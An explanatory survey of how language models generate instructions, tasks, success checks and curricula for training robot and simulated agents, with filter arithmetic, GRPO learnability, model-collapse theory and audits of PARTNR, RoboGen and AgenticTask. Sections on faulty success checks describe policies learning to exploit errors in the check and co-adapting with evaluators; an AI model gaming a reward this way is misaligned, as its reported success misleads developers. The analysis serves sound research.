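# Training data for embodied agents generated by language models: quality, diversity and curricula

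## What language models generate for embodied agents

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts through a body, such as a robot arm, a machine on wheels or legs, or a character in a simulated house or video game. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats everything outside the body as part of the environment, including the cup that a robot lifts and the people around the robot.

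An agent's policy is the learned model that turns an instruction and observations, usually camera images, into actions. Many robot policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it to output robot actions. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts VLAs with systems in which a language model writes the robot's behaviour as a program.

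Policies learn mostly from trajectories, which are recorded sequences of observations and actions. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, a robot trajectory typically holds timestamped observations, the commands sent to the robot and the conditions of the task, and sometimes the outcome as well. A trajectory that completes a task is a demonstration. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce the demonstrated actions. Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, write the objective as

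$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{(\tau,\ell)\in D}\ \sum_{t} L\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o_t, \ell),\, a_t\big)$$

Here D is a dataset of trajectories τ, each with an instruction ℓ. The observation and action at time t are o_t and a_t, and L is a penalty that grows as the policy's predicted action gets further from the recorded one. The policy takes the instruction as input at every step, so rewriting the instruction changes what the policy learns to do on request, even without new recorded motions.

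### Why robot data are scarce

People had written most of the text that language models learn from before anyone thought of training on it, but records of a robot's contact, failure and recovery do not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out. The traditional way to collect robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer logs its state and the camera images. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that recording occupies both a robot and an operator, that the operator often cannot feel what the robot touches, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

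Robots have much less training data than large language and vision-language models. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset then reported amounted to about one year. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimated that the Open X-Embodiment datasets, a large pooled robot collection, contained roughly 1/200,000 as many tokens as a large language-model corpus. Tokens are the word fragments and other small units that models process.

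Both estimates are from 2025, and collections have grown since. *RoboAtom* (2026) merges 16 sources into about 1.45 million trajectories and 16,882 hours, just under two years of continuous recording. Simulators produced about 44% of those hours. The robotics company Generalist reported in April 2026 that it had trained a model on more than half a million hours of physical interaction, or about 57 years. People wearing low-cost devices recorded that data, and the pretraining set contained no robot data. Goldberg's 100,000 years is still more than a thousand times as long, although reading time and recording time are only loosely comparable.

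Language models can write the language and code that accompany a recorded grasp, though they cannot record the grasp itself. Researchers had been looking for a cheaper way to produce this material for some time. Earlier benchmarks filled templates or relied on people. ALFRED, a household benchmark from 2020, combined templated tasks with instructions from crowd workers, and people specified the 1,000 activities of the later BEHAVIOR-1K. Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *PARTNR*, argue that both methods restrict either the variety of a dataset or its size. Human labels for existing recordings are also expensive, and often less varied than the recorded behaviour. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) gives this as the reason for automatic methods such as DIAL, which by 2023 was using vision-language models to extend language labels to unlabelled robot demonstrations. In the same year Voyager, an agent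 for the game Minecraft, took its next goals from a language model. GenSim and RoboGen, published in 2024, used models to write whole simulated tasks, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 practised in 3D games on tasks that another model set. General-purpose models have since begun to act as the agent too. Dong and colleagues cite 2026 evaluations in which GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 issued low-level robot commands directly, though their manipulation still trails their other abilities.

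### Four kinds of generated data

The generator is the language or vision-language model that writes the training data. Its output falls into four kinds, which differ in the generator's input and the source of the agent's actions.

| Product | Input to the generator | Output | Source of the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | An existing trajectory with its old instruction, or a view of the robot's surroundings | New wording, labels for parts of the trajectory, or a new request | The existing trajectory, or a fresh attempt |
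| Question-answer pairs | Images, a 3D scan or the simulator's state | A question about the scene and its answer | None |
| Tasks | A text list of rooms and objects, a library of earlier tasks, a photograph or a video | An initial state, a goal and a success check | A script, planner or agent that attempts the task |
| Curricula | The learner's record of successes and failures, or a description of the target skill | The next task, or an order or mix of tasks | The learner's own practice |

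Relabelling means writing new instructions for existing trajectories. Kuramshin and colleagues do this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in three steps. First, the model receives the old instruction and the opening frame, and lists the required sub-tasks. The frame can change this list, since "place bowl in the top drawer" takes an extra sub-task when the drawer is shut. Next, the model receives the video and returns the second at which each sub-task starts and ends. Finally, it receives the first frame of each segment and writes paraphrases that mention visible properties or positions, so a request for a blue coffee mug may become a request for the mug next to the laptop. Asking the model to segment the video without first listing the sub-tasks gave poor results. The procedure turned 82 tasks into 146 sub-tasks with no new recording.

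Other relabelling methods give the generator different evidence. *Actions as Language* (2025) gives Gemini the instruction, the logged movements of the robot's gripper along each axis, and the first and last images. Gemini then divides the trajectory into groups of movements and describes each group in words. The logged movements show which way the arm went, which a single image cannot. With either method, a wrong label leaves the recorded motion physically sound but teaches the policy to perform it in response to the wrong request.

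A language model can also write instructions for behaviour that nobody has recorded yet. AutoRT, which Dong and colleagues single out as the distinctive real-world case, proposes tasks for a fleet of physical robots based on the scene in front of each one, guided by a "constitution" of rules in the prompt. A robot or its operator must then carry out the task to produce training data.

Question-answer pairs are meant to train the agent's understanding of scenes, and they contain no actions. A pair might ask whether the mug is closer to the sink than the plate is, and give the answer. In a simulator, a program can compute that answer from the objects' coordinates, but for a photograph it depends on how a model interprets the image. The abilities Dong and colleagues mention include answering questions about 3D scans (3D-LLM) and judging distances and relative sizes (SpatialVLM). Any benefit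 to the agent's behaviour is indirect, because a model can describe a room correctly and still move badly in it.

Language models also generate whole tasks. Dong and colleagues define a task as a triple z = (ρ₀, g, c), where ρ₀ is the initial condition, g is the goal and c is the criterion for success. The success check is the code or model that applies c. Generators usually write all three parts as simulator code, but their starting material differs. GenSim starts from a library of earlier tasks, RoboGen starts from a sampled object and builds a scene around it, and Video2Policy starts from a video of a person doing something. A script, a motion planner or the policy itself then attempts the task, which produces the trajectory.

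A curriculum is the order or distribution of tasks that an agent practises. CurricuLLM uses a language model to plan the stages in advance, from simple sub-tasks to harder ones. Other systems adjust the tasks or environments to the learner's results. SimWorld Studio makes its next environments harder when the learner is succeeding and easier when it is not, and WEDGE builds environments around the current policy's failures and keeps those that are hard but still solvable. A curriculum is self-generated when a model writes or selects the tasks during training. A task setter is a model that proposes each next task based on the current scene and the agent's record.

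### One task from scene to training

Chang and colleagues generated PARTNR, a set of household tasks for a simulated robot and a human partner. One request from it, "Clear dishes from the living room", shows how the parts of a generated task fit together and where each can fail.

A program reduces the simulated house to a list of rooms and furniture. The generator, the language model Llama 3, receives this list and the names of the available objects, but no picture of the house. Names alone do not show whether an arm can reach a given shelf, so Chang and colleagues limited each house beforehand to surfaces that the agents can reach.

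From the list, the model writes the request and an initial state, in this case several dishes in the living room, with other objects as clutter. The request and the initial state have to agree. If every plate started in the kitchen, the living room would already be clear, and an agent that did nothing would succeed. Other mismatches make the task impossible, such as a request to move four cups in a scene that contains two.

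Next the simulator tries to build the scene, and a filter discards whatever does not fit. The dishes request fails if the house has no living room, and a request to fold laundry always fails because the simulator has no folding action. The filter checks only rooms, objects and permitted actions, so it misses subtler impossibilities, such as an instruction that needs one object to be in two places. Filtering also left mostly instructions that involved the same few objects and rooms, so human annotators had to rework them for variety.

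The success check is harder to get right, because a faulty one can run without an error message. In PARTNR, another model, Code Llama, writes the check as a short Python program. The program consists of propositions (such as "this plate is in the kitchen"), rules for when to test each proposition, and constraints on order. It runs over the full sequence of simulator states.

Several plausible mistakes would make the check accept the wrong outcome for the dishes. A list inside a proposition means "any of these", so a single proposition that places a plate and a fork in the kitchen is satisfied when only the plate arrives. Requiring both takes separate propositions. An object counts as being in a room if at least a quarter of its reference points lie inside, so a plate left on the threshold might pass. If the check lists only the kitchen as a destination, it wrongly rejects an agent that carries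 everything to the dining room, which the instruction also permits.

An executor then attempts the task to show that it can be done. Executors range from scripts with full information about the scene to language-model planners that choose among skills such as navigating, picking and placing. Chang and colleagues also had people try the tasks with a keyboard and mouse, and removed any task that nobody solved in six tries. If the check is sound, success shows that the task is possible, but failure may mean either that the task is impossible or that the executor is too weak. The same ambiguity arises in systems that train agents on tasks the systems generate. According to Dong and colleagues, OMNI-EPIC stores tasks that the environment makes impossible in the same archive as tasks that the agent has not yet learned.

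In the last step, training, Chang and colleagues split a large planner's successful attempts into single decisions and dropped the actions that had not executed properly. They then fine-tuned a much smaller model to predict each remaining decision from a description of the house and the actions so far. The smaller model also learns from any mistakes the check missed. If an attempt passed with a fork still on the sofa, for example, the model learns to stop at that point. The risk is greater in reinforcement learning, where the policy learns by trial and error and the check supplies the reward, because training then favours any behaviour that passes. Even with a perfect check, keeping only successes narrows the data. *Teach and Grow* observes that the most consequential events, such as unstable grasps and the states that follow earlier mistakes, are often the least likely to appear in a set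 of successful demonstrations.

### Three tests of a generated task

Dong and colleagues hold that a generated task has to pass three tests, and these provide a yardstick for generated data generally.

A generated task is valid if a developer can build its scene, some sequence of actions reaches its goal, and its success check tests for that goal. In the dishes example, this means a house with a living room, dishes that the agent can carry away, and a check that fails if a fork is left behind. A developer can examine all of this before training begins. Similarly, a relabelled instruction is valid if it describes what the agent does in the trajectory, and a question-answer pair is valid if the answer is true of the scene.

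A task is learnable if the current policy can make progress on it because it is neither trivial nor out of reach. This depends on the learner as well as the task. Clearing one plate may be useless practice both for a policy that manages it every time and for one that cannot yet pick anything up. Learnability also changes during training, so a curriculum needs an up-to-date record of the learner's attempts. GenSim, an early system, included a crude test of learnability alongside its validity checks. A task became a candidate for its library only after its code had run, a scripted demonstration had completed it, a policy trained on that task alone had succeeded at least occasionally, and a person had looked it over.

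A task is relevant if practising it builds the ability the agent is meant to acquire. A task can pass the other two tests and still fail this one. In some of PARTNR's experiments, the robot picks and places objects with "oracle" skills, which use information from the simulator that a real robot would lack. Clearing dishes under those conditions may teach the robot to plan which object to fetch and where to take it, but it cannot teach grasping.

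Developers check some of the three properties much more often than others. Dong and colleagues compared 19 systems that generate tasks or curricula. They counted only checks that a system itself runs on each task, and excluded those that rely on prompting or human evaluation. Most of the 19 check validity in full, while fewer than half check learnability. None checks relevance in full, and only WEDGE checks it in part. Relevance is also the hardest of the three for a developer to judge from the task alone, because it depends on what the agent can do after training.

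## What theory says about filtering, difficulty and repeated self-training

Most systems that generate tasks also filter them, and filters make mistakes. Simple probability calculations can show how much those mistakes matter before anyone trains a policy. Similar calculations show which tasks a learner can learn from, and how strongly repeated failure suggests that a task is impossible. Researchers agree less about what happens when models train on generated data over many rounds.

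### How much a filter cleans the data

Suppose that a share v of the generated items is valid, and that a filter passes valid items at rate t and invalid ones at rate f. The valid share of the items it keeps is

$$\frac{vt}{vt+(1-v)f}$$

If half of 1,000 tasks are valid, a filter that keeps 90% of valid tasks (t = 0.9) and 20% of invalid ones (f = 0.2) will keep 450 valid tasks and 100 invalid ones. About 18% of the tasks the policy trains on are then still invalid, and the filter has discarded 50 valid tasks.

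Filtering multiplies the ratio of valid to invalid tasks by t/f, here 4.5, whatever the starting mix. If 90% of the tasks are valid before filtering, the share rises to 98%. If only 10% are valid, it reaches just 33%, so a good filter cannot make up for a very poor generator. Reducing f helps more here than raising t. Halving f to 0.1 raises the 82% to 90%, whereas passing every valid task (t = 1) raises it only to 83%.

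A second filter with the same rates would bring the valid share to 95% if the two filters' mistakes are independent. They may not be if both filters rely on the same judge model (a language or vision-language model that scores data). If the second filter makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it removes nothing more.

Filtering also changes the mix of tasks when some kinds are invalid more often than others. Suppose a generator writes equal numbers of pick-and-place tasks and drawer-opening tasks. 80% of the pick-and-place tasks are valid, but only 20% of the drawer tasks are, perhaps because a drawer needs a working joint and clear space in front of it. The filter described above then keeps 76% of the pick-and-place tasks and 34% of the drawer tasks. Drawer tasks fall from half of the data to 31%, and 47% of those that remain are invalid, compared with 5% of the remaining pick-and-place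 tasks. Because 82% of the filtered set is still valid, the high share of invalid drawer tasks is easy to miss when validity is measured only across the whole set.

A perfect filter would narrow this set further, to 20% drawer tasks, because it would remove all the broken ones. The developer can restore the balance by generating about 2.2 times as many drawer tasks as pick-and-place tasks, but nearly half of the drawer tasks that pass the imperfect filter will still be broken.

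Using an executor as the filter can narrow the data even if every kind of task is equally valid. An executor that is good at grasping but bad at drawer tasks rejects many valid drawer tasks because it cannot do them. The policy then gets the least practice on the kinds of task the executor does worst.

### Success rates and the learning signal

A valid task can still be useless as practice. Let p be the probability that the current policy completes the task in one attempt, and let the reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The variance of the reward is p(1−p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.0475 at p = 0.05.

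Researchers often use this product as a score for learnability. *No Regrets* (2024), which studies how to choose training levels for reinforcement-learning agents, explains informally that p measures how often the agent gets a success to learn from, and 1−p measures how much it can still improve. It credits Tzannetos and colleagues with proving, for two simple learning settings, that picking tasks with the highest product maximises the expected improvement at each step. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) cautions that a similar proof for REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement-learning algorithm, requires a very simplified setting and strong assumptions.

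The case for avoiding extremes is firmer in group-normalised reinforcement learning. The best-known method of this type is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers use widely to train language models. The policy attempts the same task k times, and each attempt i receives an "advantage" that compares its reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

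Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all k attempts succeed or all k fail, every reward equals the mean. GRPO then sets every advantage to zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. For independent attempts, the probability of a mixed group is

$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k$$

With k = 8, a task at p = 0.5 gives a mixed group 99% of the time, but a task at p = 0.05 does so only 34% of the time. About two-thirds of the computing time spent on the harder task therefore produces no update. Larger groups are mixed more often, as the table shows. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the probabilities used to derive the table's last three columns.

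| Success rate p | Reward variance | Mixed groups, k = 4 | Mixed groups, k = 8 | Mixed groups, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.0475 | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.09 | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.1875 | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Both formulas peak at a success rate of 50%, and *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that several other measures do too. One is the number of success-failure pairs available for comparison in a group of attempts. A group of eight has 16 such pairs if four attempts succeed, but 7 if only one does. Zhu and colleagues stress that this result describes the strength of the reward signal in a single update, and is not a rule for keeping every task at 50% throughout a curriculum.

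There are two good reasons for that caution. First, the peak is broad. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) calculates that, with eight attempts, at least half of all groups are mixed for any p between about 0.08 and 0.92. Second, the success rate has to be estimated, and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a prediction near one half can cover both very easy and very hard tasks. A predictor that cannot distinguish tasks at p = 0 from tasks at p = 1 may assign 0.5 to all of them, although none would ever give a mixed group.

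A task's current success rate also does little to predict its later one. Ellison and colleagues compare a task whose success rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 during training with one that rises from 0.55 to 0.92. With groups of eight attempts, the share of groups containing both successes and failures rises from 34% to 83% for the first task and falls from 99% to 49% for the second. A curriculum based only on current success rates would choose the second task just as it was becoming less useful for training.

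Experiments with language models have since tested the 50% target. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports a filter that selected the training prompts whose predicted success was closest to one half. The filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in all twelve settings. The models improved significantly in four of the five settings where the candidate prompts had a mean predicted success below one half, but in none of the seven where the candidates were easier. On one small model, a target of 0.85 worked as well as 0.5. Avoiding hopeless tasks seems to matter more than hitting 50% exactly. GRPO needs a mixed group to make an update, but having one doesn't guarantee that the update will be useful.

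A faulty success check can make a worthless task look ideal. Suppose a task is impossible, but its check wrongly passes one failure in five. Its measured success rate is then 0.2, and 83% of groups of eight attempts contain both passes and failures. The task therefore looks far more useful than a valid one with a success rate of 0.05, although all the policy can learn from it is how to exploit errors in the check. Developers need to establish that tasks and their checks are valid before selecting for difficulty.

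### Agent0 and the reward for a well-judged task

A difficulty target can also serve as the reward for a task setter. Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0*, start with two copies of one language model. A proposer writes problems, mainly in mathematics, and a solver attempts them with the help of a code interpreter. The main part of the proposer's reward is

$$R = 1-2\,|\hat p-0.5|$$

This reward is 1 when p̂ is 0.5 and falls linearly to 0 as p̂ approaches 0 or 1. The proposer also gets a bonus when the solver uses its tool and a penalty when its problems resemble others in the batch. Xia and colleagues then freeze the proposer, generate a large pool of problems, and train the solver on those with p̂ between 0.3 and 0.8.

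However, nobody supplies correct answers, so p̂ is the share of the solver's ten answers that agree with the most common one, not the solver's true success rate. If all ten answers are the same and wrong, p̂ is 1 and the problem looks too easy. The proposer receives the full reward for a badly worded problem if it has two reasonable readings and the answers split five to five.

Xia and colleagues recognise that the majority answer is often wrong on such problems, so they give low-agreement problems less weight when training the solver. The proposer's reward still peaks at the same point. Agent0 still raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 49.2 to 58.2, so a noisy difficulty signal can help. In a simulator, a sound success check could replace the majority vote, and the proposer would then get no reward for an impossible task, because p̂ would be 0.

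### Why an impossible task looks like a hard one

Even a long run of failures is weak evidence that a task is impossible. Suppose that 20% of generated tasks are impossible, and that the policy completes each of the others with probability 0.05. The chance that one of these hard but valid tasks produces 20 failures in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a task with 20 straight failures is impossible is

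$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.95^{20}}\approx 0.41$$

Twenty failures therefore only double the initial 20% probability that the task is invalid, so it is still more likely to be valid than not. Reaching 95% takes 85 failures. At two minutes per attempt, that would occupy a real robot for almost three hours, although a simulator can run many attempts in parallel. If the valid tasks are harder, with p = 0.01, reaching 95% takes 431 failures. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) gives the expected number of attempts to a first success as 1/p, which is 100 in that case.

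These figures assume independent attempts. When a policy repeats the same mistake, each failure gives less information, so real training runs may need more attempts.

Ellison and colleagues estimate a task's success rate from only four attempts. If all four fail, the unadjusted estimate is zero, and the curriculum might never try the task again. To avoid this, they add half a success to the count and one attempt to the total, which gives an estimate of 0.1. At that rate, the next group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing at least one success.

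Repeated failure is stronger evidence that a task is impossible when the executor is more capable. If people could complete each valid task half the time, six failures would raise the probability that a task is impossible from 20% to 94%. This supports PARTNR's rule of removing tasks that nobody solved in six tries, although the right threshold depends on how capable the people are.

Another option is to make the task easier and see whether success appears. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) studies reasoning problems in the "dead zone", meaning those a language model almost never solves within one group of attempts. Giving the model the opening part of a reference solution made a substantial fraction of these problems learnable, so many had been hard rather than impossible. A robotics developer could try something similar in a simulator by starting the robot close to the goal, for example with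 the gripper already around the drawer handle. Success from there would show that the last part of the task is possible, but not that the robot can reach the handle.

### Model collapse and the replies to it

So far the generator has stayed fixed, but a different problem can arise when each model trains on the previous model's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set. Early on, models lose the rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

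The core of the argument assumes only that samples are finite. If a generator writes 100 tasks per round, of which 1% on average involve opening a jar, a given round has a 37% chance of containing no jar task. A generator trained only on such a round has no examples of jar tasks and will never write one. Other kinds of task disappear in the same way, and given enough rounds only one kind remains. This happens even if every generator learns its training set perfectly. Limited models and imperfect training procedures add further errors.

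Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for a bell curve repeatedly fitted to samples from the previous fit. Its spread shrinks to zero while its distance from the original grows without limit. Both proofs assume that each generation is fitted only to data from the last one. In their experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model, performance worsened over the generations when none of the original data was kept, but fell only slightly when 10% of it was kept in each round.

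Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers do not normally delete their old data. They compare replacing the data each round with adding each new batch to everything collected so far. For linear regression, let E₁ be the test error of the first model, which trains on real data only. The error of the nth model is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=E_1\,n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\ \le\ \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1$$

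By the tenth model, replacement has multiplied the error by 10, compared with 1.55 for accumulation. With accumulation, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise contributes 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum of these contributions never exceeds about 1.64. The larger volume of data only partly explains the difference, because replacing the data with ever larger, purely generated sets slows the error's growth but does not limit it.

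Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained small language models on children's stories and diffusion models on molecules. With image models trained on faces, however, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces lost details such as glasses but kept broad features such as gender. This matches the original argument's prediction that rare cases would disappear first.

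Part of the remaining dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count eight definitions across 28 papers. Two research groups even disagreed about the same figure, in which error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. One called it collapse because the error had risen at all, while the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat.

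There is also substantive disagreement about whether accumulating data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that collapse can persist in mixtures of real and generated data, and that accumulation may only delay it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation prevents collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly despite accumulation.

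A result from November 2026 gives an exact boundary for one simple case. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a bell curve fitted to an accumulating pool in which nobody can tell real samples from generated ones. Let α_t be the generated share of the batch added in round t, and w_t that batch's share of the whole pool. The fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if

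$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,w_t=\infty$$

Each term is the share of fresh real data that enters the pool in one round. With batches of equal size, w_t shrinks roughly as 1/t, and the sum of 1/t is infinite, so any fixed share of real data, even 1%, is enough to eliminate the error eventually. With no fresh real data, the sum is zero and the error stays bounded but never disappears, in line with Gerstgrasser and colleagues. The estimate of the mean improves at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is generated. Beyond one half, it improves more slowly, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as the generated share approaches 100%.

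Filtering is another way to bring in outside information. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on what remains. Filtering reduces random error but can introduce bias. In their linear model, performance can improve in the early rounds, but in the long run the model's estimate of the truth converges to the verifier's. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not the value it reaches. An image model that started with 500 handwritten digits produced much clearer digits after 40 filtered rounds, while without a filter its output degraded badly.

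Filtering inside a loop can also reduce variety faster than chance does. In the drawer example, suppose the developer retrains the generator on the kept tasks after each round, and the pass rates stay at 34% for drawer tasks and 76% for the others. Drawer tasks fall from 50% of the data to 31%, then 17%, then 8%. In practice, the generator might learn to write better drawer tasks, which would slow the decline.

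### When a simulator or the world supplies the outcome

The simplest collapse arguments assume that a model supplies everything in the next training set, which is usually not true of embodied training. In the dishes task from PARTNR, a language model writes the request and the success check, but the simulator computes where the plate ends up. If the policy drops the plate, the trajectory records the drop, even if every model would have predicted success. Each round therefore adds information about the consequences of actions, and this information comes from the simulator rather than an earlier language model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewards based on such observable changes from rewards that a model derives from its own confidence or from agreement among its answers, as Agent0 does.

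The simulator does not affect which tasks the generator proposes, though, so the mix of tasks can still narrow. It can keep narrowing if the generator's output is fed back into it, either because the developer retrains it on its own tasks or because it takes its examples from a growing library of its earlier tasks, as GenSim's generator does. Without this feedback, a developer who uses an unchanging commercial model still inherits its biases, but they do not compound.

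| Training set-up | Source of the outcome | What can still drift over repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A language model trained on its own unchecked answers | The model itself | Both questions and answers |
| Relabelled robot recordings | The original recording | The instructions |
| Generated tasks in a physics simulator | The simulator's physics | The mix of tasks, and behaviour that exploits errors in the check or the physics |
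| Generated tasks in a learned world model | A model's prediction | All of the above, and the predicted physics if the world model retrains on its own output |
| Generated tasks on a real robot | The physical world | The mix of tasks, and the success labels if a judge model assigns them |

Dong and colleagues distinguish physics simulators, which keep an explicit record of the state of the scene, from world models, which learn from data to predict what happens next. A physics simulator can be wrong about friction, for example, but its error stays the same from one round of training to the next. The original collapse argument does apply to a world model that retrains on its own predictions.

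Success checks are the other weak point, because they correspond to the verifier in the analysis by Yi and colleagues. That analysis concerns linear regression and does not carry over exactly to a robot policy, but in both cases repeated training pulls the model towards whatever the check accepts. Yang and colleagues warn that policies, generators and evaluators can adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines. For example, if the dishes check accepts plates left on the threshold, the policy's recorded success rate rises, and a task setter that relies on that record moves on to harder tasks. More practice in the same loop will not expose the mistake, but a separately written check could.

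## Inspections of generated tasks and success checks

Several research groups have inspected generated tasks, by hand or with a simulator, and counted the faulty ones. The share they found faulty ranges from about one in eight to nearly nine in ten, partly because they counted different things. A person can judge whether an instruction makes sense and whether the success check matches it, while a robot's attempt can show that the task is physically possible, which is a harder standard to meet.

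### Adapting verified examples in PARTNR

Chang and colleagues carried out the most complete early audit, on the household tasks in PARTNR. When their language model invented tasks freely from a description of a house, they had to discard or edit about 90% of the instructions. They corrected 1,000 tasks by hand, then gave the model one of these verified tasks to adapt for each new house. A request to clear dishes from the living room, for example, might become a request to clear toys from the bedroom. By their rough estimate, only about 10% of the adapted instructions needed discarding or editing.

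Examples also improved the success checks. The model wrote a correct check about half the time without them, and 92% of the time when the prompt included the example task's verified check. The drawback is that all 100,000 tasks were derived from 1,000 originals.

### A worked success check

A PARTNR check consists of propositions, dependencies and constraints. In one task, the agents must take a ball and a bat to the kitchen, put them side by side, and afterwards move both to the closet. The check has five propositions:

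- P0: the ball is in the kitchen
- P1: the bat is in the kitchen
- P2: the ball is next to the bat
- P3: the ball is in the closet
- P4: the bat is in the closet

Each proposition has a geometric definition. For P2, the boxes that enclose the two objects must overlap in height and lie no more than 50 cm apart horizontally.

Dependencies control when the program tests a proposition. It tests P2 only while P0 and P1 are true. Without that rule, the agents could leave the ball and bat at opposite ends of the kitchen and still pass by putting them together in the closet. It tests P3 and P4 only after P0 and P1 have been true. Otherwise, if both objects started in the closet, the agents would get credit for the last step before they had moved anything.

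Constraints control how the agents must satisfy the propositions. A temporal constraint requires the ball to reach the kitchen before the closet. A terminal constraint lists the propositions that must still hold at the end, and PARTNR's annotation template includes all of them by default. Whoever writes this check must therefore exempt the kitchen propositions, or no attempt could pass, because the ball cannot finish in both rooms. If the agents must fill any cup and then take it to the table, another type of constraint requires them to use the same cup for both steps.

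The program reports the share of propositions that the agents satisfied and counts the task as a success only if that share is 100%. One wrong proposition or constraint can therefore make the result wrong, even if the rest of the task is sound.

### What the PARTNR audit found

Chang and colleagues inspected 100 adapted tasks from each of four types. Spatial tasks specify where objects go relative to each other, temporal tasks specify an order, and heterogeneous tasks include steps that only the human partner can do.

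| Share correct | No special constraints | Spatial | Temporal | Heterogeneous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 89% | 87% | 91% | 93% | 90% |
| Success check | 97% | 85% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Both | 86% | 74% | 85% | 85% | 83% |

The last row is the product of the two above it, which assumes that faulty instructions and faulty checks occur independently. If the two kinds of fault never occurred in the same task, 82% of tasks would be sound, and if they overlapped as much as possible, 90% would be. The reported 83% is therefore close to the lowest possible figure.

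The most common fault in the instructions was a reference to something absent from the house, such as a washing machine. This affected between 3% and 7% of the instructions of each type, even though the simulator had already filtered the tasks. The simulator can detect when an object in a check is missing, because a check has to name a particular object, but instructions in ordinary language are less precise. For example, a house may have no dining room but have a table where people eat, so an instruction that mentions the dining table may or may not be a mistake. Other instructions contradicted themselves, described something that was already true at the start, or were too vague to test, such as "Set the table for dinner", which doesn't specify how many places to set.

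Faulty checks could reject correct attempts or accept incorrect ones. For a request to move a cable to the bedroom, the model wrote a check that required the cable to be on the bed, so an agent that put it on the bedroom desk would fail. Other checks ignored the order specified in the instruction and so accepted steps done in the wrong order. These ordering errors were most common in spatial tasks, where they affected 7% of the sample. The model sometimes attached a "next to" requirement to the wrong stage, a mistake that the first dependency in the ball-and-bat check prevents.

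People checked all of PARTNR's validation and test tasks for correctness, but only 2,000 of its 100,000 training tasks. If the 83% accuracy figure holds for the other 98,000, nearly 17,000 of them have a faulty instruction or success check, not counting any that human players later removed.

### RoboGen and AgenticTask

RoboGen, which builds a simulated scene around a sampled object, had a similar share of faulty tasks. Dong and colleagues reported that 19 of its 155 tasks (12%) failed because of errors in the scene or the reward. A scene error can make the goal unreachable, and a reward error trains the robot towards the wrong outcome. With such a small sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 18%, so RoboGen was not clearly more reliable than PARTNR.

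Both systems used language models that are now old. *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticTask, which uses GPT-6 Astra to create variations of kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa simulator. The model has less freedom than it would in RoboGen because it chooses from the objects, layouts and other settings that an existing task supports, and the simulator then builds the scene. A second agent, which uses the same model but keeps a separate history, attempts the new tasks with a simulated robot.

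In about 99 hours, the system made 20,323 attempts to construct a task and saved 16,450 tasks (81%). Software failures in the worker processes that build the scenes caused 3,441 of the 3,873 unsuccessful attempts, and another 339 were rejected as duplicates.

A saved task is one that the system built and stored, but it did not necessarily pass the physical checks. About 12,650 of the attempts (62.26%) passed these checks, so at least roughly 3,800 of the saved tasks had not.

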